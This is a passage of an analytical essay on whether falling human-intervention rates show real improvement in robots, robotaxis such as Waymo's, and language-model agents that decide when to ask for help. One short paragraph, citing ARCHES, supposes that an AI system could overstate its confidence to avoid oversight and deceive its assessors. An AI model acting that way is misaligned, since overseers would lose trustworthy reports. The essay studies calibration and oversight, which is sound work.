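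ThriftyDAgger therefore uses two tests, much as Chernova and Veloso's learner did. The novelty test measures how much the recommended action varies among several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The risk test uses

risk = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in situation s, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help if either number is above its threshold. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own and the risk is below its median. This stricter rule for handing back control prevents frequent switching.

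The supervisor chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the system sets the thresholds from it. The system ranks all the situations the robot has visited by risk and puts the risk threshold at the 99th percentile, then does the same for novelty. After 10,000 situations, the robot asks for help when a new one looks riskier than all but 100 of them, or more novel than all but 100. In a simulated task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The total is nearly twice the target because the target applies to each test separately.

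The task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues tested the trained robots with and without a person available.

| Method | Human takeovers per successful trial | Success with help available | Success without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 17 of 20 | 24 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.15 | 20 of 20 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 0.33 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
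| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 1.39 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both tests | 1.35 | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |

The version with only the risk test asked for help about a quarter as often as the full version, but it failed 8 of 20 trials even with a person available to help. SafeDAgger's robot asked most often, but without help it succeeded in 24 of 100 trials, the same as a robot trained on ordinary demonstrations. Corrections seem to help only if the robot asks for them in the right places.

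In a second experiment, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, and here it succeeded more often as it needed less help. With HG-DAgger, takeovers per successful trial fell from 1.55 during training to 0.40 afterwards, and the robot completed 10 of 15 trials without help. ThriftyDAgger did about as well, with 12 of 15, while a robot trained only on demonstrations completed none of 15. The experiment is small, and since the supervisor chose when to take over under HG-DAgger, the supervisor's growing trust in the robot may explain part of the fall in takeovers.

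A robot can also ask for help more often while needing less human work. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's requests per successful trial rose from 0.88 during training to 1.35 afterwards, but the person's actions per trial fell from 43.6 to 21.3 because each takeover was shorter.

### A budget decides the request rate in advance

A system that keeps resetting its thresholds to meet a 1% budget will ask for help at roughly 1% of steps, however well the robot performs. If the robot improves, the risk threshold drops along with its risk scores, and the robot asks for help in situations it would once have handled alone. If the supervisor halves the budget, requests will fall by about half, even if the robot has learned nothing. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget after training and at night, when fewer people are available.

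*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives an example in which an uncertainty score with a fixed threshold missed a safety violation, then triggered a request for help when the agent was behaving correctly. The paper argues for rules that adapt as the agent changes. Such rules may well use people's time better, but they make it harder to compare request rates from different months.

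Staffing also limits how much help robots can get when a few people look after many of them. If each of ten people can help one robot at a time, at most 10% of a fleet of 100 can get help at once, even if half the fleet is stuck. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) is a family of methods for deciding which robots get help. Each robot computes its own priority score, based on factors such as novelty and risk, and an allocator sends the available people to the robots with the highest scores. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes tests with 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, and with four real arms and two people.

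The measure of success in this work is the return on human effort,

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human actions),

for M people and N robots. It rewards a fleet for doing more with less help, but it can also rise when the robots get worse. Suppose 10 people and 100 robots earn a total reward of 900 with 99 human actions, for a score of 0.90. If the reward falls to 600 and the human actions to 49, the score rises to 1.20, although the fleet now gets a third less done.

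Letting robots ask for help seems to make better use of people than having them watch everything. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots. When participants watched all three and decided when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks. When the robots asked for help using ThriftyDAgger, they completed 9.2, and participants played a card-matching game between requests.

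### Success after learning on the job

*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, an early system in which a robot learns while in use. A person watches and takes over when necessary. The robot then retrains on its own work and the corrections, weighting the data according to where the person stepped in. Its developers hoped later systems would detect errors without constant human supervision.

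More recent work starts from vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains such a model with demonstrations, then coaching with corrections, then practice. The company considers it fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

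Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain the method, called RECAP, in *π∗0.6*. A person records whether each trial succeeded. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to label each action "good" if it was better than expected and "bad" if it wasn't. The robot's model then trains on all the actions and their labels. At work, it runs with the "good" label. Human corrections are automatically labelled "good", although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't correct robots consistently.

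For T-shirts and shorts, the robots had two rounds of 300 trials without corrections, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. For cardboard boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 trials without corrections and 360 with them. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labelling it within ten minutes. For making espresso and folding more varied laundry, practice and corrections roughly halved the failure rate. Human raters judged the trials. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the more varied laundry.

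The robots became more competent, but this doesn't show that they needed less help over time, because the researchers planned the same number of corrected box trials for both rounds. The shirt experiment also shows that practice without corrections can improve a robot, so corrections can't account for all of the gains.

AgiBot's *SOP* tests the effect of corrections more directly. Ten robots shared one model, and people corrected them for three hours as they restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. The model finished with success rates between 94% and 98%. Each figure for laundry and boxes comes from only 50 trials, so a measured rate of 96% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The shelf tests used familiar objects. All 40 came from the pool used in the model's original training, and about 70% of them typically appeared again during the three hours.

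Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on 16 robots and eight tasks for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The robots learned from their successes and failures as well as from human takeovers. The model's average score was 0.95. On the four long tasks, which included brewing tea and packing shoes, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model trained only on demonstrations. With the same amount of time, HG-DAgger reached 0.73 and a version of RECAP reached 0.77. In *SOP*, HG-DAgger did better than RECAP, so which method is better probably depends on the tasks and the set-up.

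The scoring in Wang and colleagues' study is unusually clear about help. Trained raters gave each step of a long task 1 point if the robot completed it entirely by itself, 0.5 if it made a small mistake or needed one retry, and 0 if it failed after several attempts. A score of 0.91 is an average across steps, not the share of runs that were flawless. A robot that needed one retry in every five-step run would score 0.90 with no flawless runs.

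*BEE* (2026) reports a method that succeeded more often than others and needed less help. The method learns how a person would correct each proposed movement, and keeps the robot's movements close to the person's only where the corrections are consistent. With the same amount of new data, it averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated task, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also had the lowest intervention rate on all three real tasks. This is good evidence that a robot can perform better with less help, though the paper compares different methods instead of following one robot over time.

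### Reports of less help

*ARMADA* (2025) describes robots that detect their own failures and call for help, as Sirius's developers had hoped robots would. Over three rounds of evaluation, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA started with a higher rate, which left more room for it to fall. The robots would also have called for help less often if their failure detector had missed more failures.

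Reports from businesses raise the same problem. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. One of them, Weave, has robots that fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold is going wrong. Including Weave's data in the model's initial training cut interventions per load by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Missed grasps are a useful check because a robot either picks up the cloth or doesn't. But Weave doesn't report how many finished items were badly folded.

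The other company, Ultra, reports that a robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as in Weave's charts, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control. Ultra also reports higher success rates with the newer model. But Ultra's staff correct mistakes during the work, so a correctly packed order may have needed human help.

Both companies also switched to newer general models, which can reduce interventions even if nobody has corrected the robot on its particular job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that performs a wide range of tasks as well as models tuned for each one. A business that installs such a model may need fewer interventions because the robot is more competent, but the drop wouldn't show that the business's own corrections had worked.

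Researchers are also trying to eliminate human corrections after initial training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that fleets of up to 96 robots improved on five tasks by learning from their own attempts, and that success was generally higher with larger fleets. In *ESI* (2026), an AI teacher supplies the corrections. With such a teacher, a robot's requests to people could fall to zero even if it still needed as much help as before.

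### What would settle the question

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, recommends reporting intervention rates together with success rates, a description of the failure detector and the data used to calibrate it. A good test would also compare the same robot before and after several months of corrections, with the same rule for asking and the same threshold. If the two versions' confidence scores are on different scales, the researchers would first have to calibrate both on the same cases.

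Both versions would work in rooms and with objects that neither had trained on. ARMADA took a step in this direction by collecting towel-folding data in three scenes and testing the retrained robot in a fourth. People who didn't know which version they were watching would score every trial the robot completed without help. Where failure was harmless, the researchers would also refuse help in a random half of the trials in which the robot asked for it, to see whether it could have managed alone.

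Suppose the old version asks for help in 40 of 100 trials and fails 3 of the other 60, while the new version asks in only 10 and so handles 30 more trials alone. If the refused requests suggest that the old version would have failed 12 of those 30, it would have failed 15 of the 90 in total. A new version that also fails 15 of its 90 unaided trials has only become more confident, while one that fails four or five has become more competent.

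The researchers would need about 430 unaided trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unaided success from 90% to 95%. With 16 robots and five-minute tasks, those 860 trials would take about four and a half hours, not counting the time to reset the tasks or the trials in which a person helped.

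## What do falling intervention rates show about robotaxis?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars ask people for help materially less often per mile than they used to. Outsiders can't check this because Waymo doesn't disclose its request rate, and neither do its main American competitors. The public evidence comes from crash statistics, a power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers, and errors recorded by cameras on school buses.

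### Advice from a distance

In early 2026, seven companies described their use of remote workers in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks can request advice from a remote worker, for example at an unusual road closure. A truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

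Waymo's cars also request help themselves. According to Waymo's letter, these requests may be about whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle, and workers usually answer within seconds. Waymo's workers can't steer the cars, but Tesla's remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

A safety driver watches the road from inside the car and intervenes when something looks wrong. A driver who is paying attention can catch a confident error, but the operator in the Tempe crash was not paying attention. Waymo's remote workers see only the cases that the cars send them. A company that removes its safety drivers therefore loses a check on confident errors, and its count of takeovers falls to zero however well the cars drive.

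Motional, another robotaxi company, has explained how the answers can become training data. *A Path Forward* (Butron, 2022) describes a worker who draws a line around an obstacle for the car to follow. If the path works, Motional has a person's solution to a problem the car couldn't solve, along with the car's sensor recordings. It can train a neural network on such examples. The next time a car gets stuck in a similar place, the network proposes a path for the worker to approve. This saves work, but the worker may accept the proposal too readily, as Dai warned about predictions in general.

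### What a request rate leaves out

A request doesn't always mean that a Waymo car needs help. Waymo told Markey that its cars may request more context even when they can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. Suppose cars send 1,000 requests and resolve 900 of them within five seconds. If Waymo made the cars wait five seconds before sending a request, the request rate would fall by 90%, though the cars would be no more competent or confident.

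Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The company credits better lane changes and other avoidance skills. That may well be right, but the share could also fall without any improvement if other kinds of interaction became more common. For example, if static obstacles caused 900 interactions in both years while the total rose from 1,000 to 15,000, their share would fall from 90% to 6%.

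Staffing doesn't reveal the rate either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for February 2026 of about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, 3,000 cars and more than four million miles a week. That is one worker for every 43 cars, or one hour on duty for every 340 miles. If each answer takes 30 seconds, workers would answer one request every 2.8 miles if they were always busy, and one every 57 miles if they were busy 5% of the time.

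### Disengagements in California

The best-known public figures count disengagements rather than requests for help. A disengagement was recorded when the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or when the safety driver had to take over immediately for safety. From the mid-2010s, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year. People often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

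These rankings were unreliable because companies tested on different roads, gave their drivers different instructions and used their own judgement about which takeovers to report. Suppose two companies each drive identical cars for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and reports 100 disengagements. The other tells them to take over only to prevent a crash, and reports ten. The second company seems ten times better, although its cars are the same and its testing is more dangerous.

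A takeover also doesn't show what would have happened without it. For its first report, Google, whose project later became Waymo, simulated 69 safety takeovers as if the driver had not intervened, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. This is much more informative than the number of takeovers, but it depends on an accurate simulator. The reports also covered only testing, not commercial driverless service.

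### What Cruise disclosed

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was more open about remote help. In 2022 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told Reuters that he saw no reason to ever get rid of remote helpers, since customers liked to know a person was available. In November 2023, Vogt wrote that Cruise's cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in complex city driving. The company also said that a car asked for help every four or five miles. At an average of 12 mph, a car that asks every four and a half miles asks about every 22 minutes, so the two figures are consistent if each request takes about 40 seconds, or 3% of that time.

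Vogt added that reducing the share much further would save little money. Under the cost rule, a company that finds help cheap has little reason to make its cars ask for less, so a steady request rate doesn't mean the cars have stopped improving. The rate also gave little information about Cruise's most serious failure, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California's regulators had already withdrawn Cruise's permit after that incident, and the company later shut down its robotaxi service.

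### The night the requests came together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began sending some cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 pm the cars' requests for help had risen far above their usual volume and answers were taking longer, so some cars stood at intersections with dark signals and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

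Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the commission's definition counts as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that nobody can tell whether a car actually needed help without reviewing each stop.

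San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a harsher account. It reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker.

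The backlog shows why a low average request rate can be misleading. In an invented example, 840 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, seven workers are busy. If the requests are independent, 15 workers are enough about 99.8% of the time. Then a blackout makes every car request help after every six minutes of driving. The 15 workers can answer only 30 requests a minute, so the queue grows until about 180 cars are moving and 660 are standing still. Each car then drives for six minutes and waits for 22. Real cars can resolve some problems without help, but they also block one another, which makes the waits longer.

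Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and worried about what would happen in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew a lesson about staffing, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

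The order in which workers answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might have required moving another first. A system that treats each car as independent can't plan that order. Smith has also observed that the wider industry has poor methods for sorting requests when there are too many to answer, and speculates that this may help explain the jams.

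### More decisive cars

After the power cut, Waymo said it had set its confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was refining them to match its current scale. It also said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Either change would reduce requests, the first by changing when the cars ask for confirmation and the second by helping them decide without it.

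Information about an outage can make a car's confidence more accurate. Suppose that on an ordinary day, nine in ten signals that look dark to a car really are out, and the tenth is lit but obscured by glare. If real outages are 100 times as common inside a blackout area, the odds that a dark-looking signal is out rise from 9:1 to 900:1, or from 90% to 99.9%. The car would then rightly ask for help less often, even with the same confidence threshold.

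Waymo's reference to scale suggests that it may have lowered the threshold too, because the size of a fleet affects how harmful it is to ask but not the chance that a light is out. Under Chow's formula, if a wrong crossing is 1,000 times as bad as a short wait for an answer, a car should ask when it is less than 99.9% sure. If a surge makes asking 20 times as bad, because the waiting car blocks an intersection for many minutes, the threshold drops to 98%. A car that is 99% sure should therefore ask on an ordinary day but go ahead in a blackout.

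That would be a reasonable policy, and probably cheaper than hiring enough workers for the worst day. In the example with 840 cars, preventing the queue would take either about 65 workers instead of 15 or an 80% cut in requests. But a car that crosses with 99% confidence is wrong more often than one that waits for a reliable answer. Waymo has not said whether it changed any threshold or how often its cars made mistakes at the dark signals they crossed, so we can't tell from the fall in requests whether the cars got better at crossing them.

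Waymo also told the commission that it now has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert addresses the false assumption that requests arrive independently, because it lets the company suspend service before a queue builds up.

### Seven companies and no rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked each of the seven companies how often its vehicles call for help and how often the answer changes what a vehicle does. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none of them would disclose the frequency, and they gave different reasons in their letters.

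| Company | What it told Markey about frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Aurora | It varies, and the company has the procedures to support its trucks |
| May Mobility | It changes constantly, and companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead |
| Motional | No rate, only the falling share of static obstacles |
| Nuro | Operational details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
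| Tesla | No answer to the question, and a general reference to trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen, the raw number is not material, and the data are trade secrets |
| Zoox | No rate, only that its robotaxis notify workers when they need more input |

May Mobility's objection is fair when applied to comparisons between companies, for the same reasons that made disengagement rankings unreliable. It is a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a company could use one definition for several years and let outsiders follow the trend. The commercial objection may also be sincere, but a regulator could see the figures in confidence.

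Frequent help would not necessarily undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, although Markey's report argues that it would. A cautious car may ask for confirmation of decisions it would nearly always get right. The report also found that about half of Waymo's remote workers were in the Philippines and held local driving licences, and that signal delays varied widely between companies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that the senator had asked the road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing legislation with reporting requirements.

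California's data have a similar gap. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. But *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports that the companies' public reports were heavily redacted because the companies claimed confidentiality.

### A wrong answer beside a school bus

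On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

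The car was right to ask for help, but the worker gave it the wrong answer. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one didn't. If Waymo had trained its cars on that answer without checking it, they might have learned to pass such buses without asking.

Markey's report raises the possibility that the worker lacked a US licence or saw outdated images. The first explanation is unlikely because the worker was in the US, and Waymo's workers with foreign licences are abroad. The NTSB has not said whether delay played a part.

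Other school-bus violations may have involved no request for help. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Cameras on some of its buses record passing vehicles whether or not a car has asked for help, so they can catch confident errors that a log of requests would miss.

Waymo finished a software fix in November 2025 and filed a recall the following month. A year later, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a review of the fix because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came afterwards. The fix therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. If the regulator counted from August 2025, about three quarters of the school days it covered came after the fix, so most of the incidents could have happened then even if the daily rate fell.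 The total number of incidents isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

### The position in late 2026

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that its cars are competent. Waymo calculates that they have had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 35 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 38. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it measures the cars and their remote workers together. It also leaves out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking an ambulance.

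Recent failures suggest that the cars still make mistakes without recognising them. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Police also directed traffic by hand during the San Francisco power cut, so a car that crosses dark intersections more decisively must follow those signals correctly. No public evidence links the recall to the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

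Growth will increase the pressure to reduce how often the cars ask for help. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At February's ratio of remote workers to cars, Waymo would need about 470 workers on duty at any time. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the remote work each car creates by 85%.

Waymo looks for mistakes in cases that no remote worker sees. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an AI "Critic" that examines the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week and flags bad driving. This could make feedback much less one-sided, as long as the Critic doesn't share the cars' blind spots. Waymo hasn't published how often the Critic misses errors that people would notice.

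Tesla has a much shorter record. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the company's Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously. In September, Tesla announced a total of one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By November, its service in some cities included Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (AFP, 2026, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*).

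The number of unsupervised miles shows how far Tesla has been willing to let its cars drive alone, but it doesn't measure how well they drove. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have fewer than one serious crash per million miles, so even a million miles without one would be weak evidence that the cars drive well. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. That count leaves out the times operators helped and no crash followed, so it can't show how much the cars rely on them.

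Tesla told Markey that it checks its remote workers by randomly auditing help requests. Those audits can catch an answer like the one in Austin, but not an error that a car makes without requesting help.

### What would settle the question

A company would have to report requests for help per mile, broken down by cause, along with every change to the rules for when its cars ask. The invented figures below show why the overall rate isn't enough.

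| Cause | Requests per 1,000 miles, before | After | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked lane | 20 | 8 | trained the cars on workers' answers |
| Cabin check | 12 | 3 | made the cars wait longer before asking |
| Dark signal | 5 | 1 | lowered the threshold |
| School bus | 3 | 3 | nothing |
| Total | 40 | 15 | |

Requests fall by 25, but learning accounts for at most 12 of that drop. The company should also report the longest waits during surges, since a monthly average would hide an evening like the one in San Francisco.

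The company would then need the error rate in cases where the cars no longer ask people for help. Suppose the old software would have asked for help at 1,000 recorded dark traffic signals and the new software asks at 200. Reviewers who don't know what the car decided could judge a random 300 of the other 800. If the new software was right in all 300, its error rate across the 800 is probably below 1%. If it was wrong in 15, the rate is about 5%, which means about 40 bad crossings among the 800.

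A random sample of all driving would contain too few stopped school buses to measure errors around them. The company would have to review every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus, including those the software didn't recognise. It could find the unrecognised ones by comparing its recordings with those from the buses' own cameras.

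## Do language-model agents know when to ask?

A language-model agent writes text that other software turns into actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Unlike a robotaxi, which always does the same job, it may repair a program in the morning and sort loan applications in the afternoon. Its developers can't test it in advance on every kind of case in which it might need help, so it has to estimate how likely it is to succeed without help. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can learn a good rule for when to ask, but to apply the rule it has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and models often get that estimate wrong.

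### Where an agent's confidence comes from

An invoice classifier gives a probability to each code on a fixed list and chooses one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and repeats. Developers have several ways to get a confidence score for a whole answer or action from this process.

Of the ways to estimate how sure a model is, using its token probabilities takes the least computation. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 is surer of its choice than a model that splits its probability almost evenly between two. But these numbers reflect wording as well as content. A model that is equally likely to begin with "The" or "It" looks unsure, even if both sentences would go on to name the same building. Many commercial services also don't provide these probabilities, or provide them only once the answer is complete,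 as Shaikh (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*.

A developer can also ask the model to state a percentage. This works with any service, but the percentage is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. The developer can instead ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If nine name the same building, the score is 0.9. This takes about ten times as much computation, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time. Finally, the developer can train a separate classifier to predict success from signals such as token probabilities. The classifier needs past tasks with known outcomes, which are scarce if people check only the cases the agent sends them.

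Training on human ratings can distort these scores. A model first learns to predict text, and if a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 70%. Developers then usually train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters favour an answer that is right 70% of the time, the model gets the highest ratings by always giving it. The probability it assigns to that answer can then climb towards 1 while its accuracy stays at 70%. Raters who can't check the facts may also prefer an assured tone. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards.

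A system with reasons to avoid oversight could also overstate its confidence. Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that calibrated reports may be fundamentally harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors.

### Guessing instead of declining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the "hallucination rate".

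Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 300, a model with a rate of 60% answers 180 wrongly and declines 120, while a model with a rate of 5% answers 15 wrongly and declines 285. Both models know the same amount, but a person who relies on the first will act on far more errors.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows when to ask, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The measure leaves out questions that the model declines but could have answered. It also deals with factual questions, while an agent mostly has to decide whether to take an action.

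### Eight models and their thresholds

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested that decision more directly, using records of real human decisions. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. It was then given its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

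In the main test, each case came with a hint about how reliable a simple rule had been on similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers fitted a straight line to how often each model asked for help at each stated accuracy, and used it to find the accuracy at which the model would ask half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold. They hadn't told the models how bad an error or a request for help would be, so the thresholds show how the models behave by default.

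| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano: 91% | GPT-5-mini: 53% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Mistral Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if the rule were never wrong. The thresholds of the two Qwen models differ by 25 percentage points, and those of the two GPT-5 models by 38. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model asks more readily than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model asks less readily.

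All eight models were right between 75% and 80% of the time on average. A firm that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could therefore see its request rate fall sharply with hardly any change in accuracy. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact thresholds matter less than the finding that a firm can't guess them from a model's name or size.

The researchers also removed the hint to estimate what accuracy each model assumed. If a model asked as often without a hint as it had with a hint of 90%, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an average estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points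 on some Wikipedia comments. These errors cancelled out in the average, as they did for the utility and legal bills that both scored 0.90.

A model's confidence and its threshold can also have opposite effects on how often it asks for help, so an operator needs to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97% on average, the highest of the eight models, but it asked for help readily because its threshold was so high.

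### What examples can teach

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' threshold for asking. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking. By Chow's formula, the models should then ask whenever their chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
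| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither stating the costs nor allowing more reasoning did much for Qwen by itself. More reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also asked less often and acted alone too much. It needed to be told the costs and have room to work out what they implied. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences may be chance.

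Training on examples worked much better, at least with the hint. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. If the hint gives an accuracy of 60% and an error costs four times as much as asking, the expected cost of acting is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 times the cost of asking, so the model should ask. After training, it made the right choice in nearly every test, with errors costing anywhere from 2 to 50 times as much as a request. It was also right every time on the film cases, which it hadn't trained on.

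When the researchers removed the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Suppose an error counts as much as four requests. If the true accuracy is 60% and the model makes up 80%, it calculates that acting alone has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 requests, which is less than one request, so it wrongly acts alone. At this weighting, the model without the hint chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. When an error counts as much as 50 requests, the model would ask with either figure, so making up the accuracy doesn't change its choice.

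This is the closest test of whether supervised examples can teach a model when to ask. The examples taught the model what to do with a known chance of error, and that skill carried over to a new subject, but they didn't teach it to estimate the chance itself. A coding agent has no hint attached to each command, so it would still need a confidence score from one of the sources described above. The training answers also came from a formula, whereas a working system gets its supervised hard cases from people.

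### A forecast of failure is not a reason to ask

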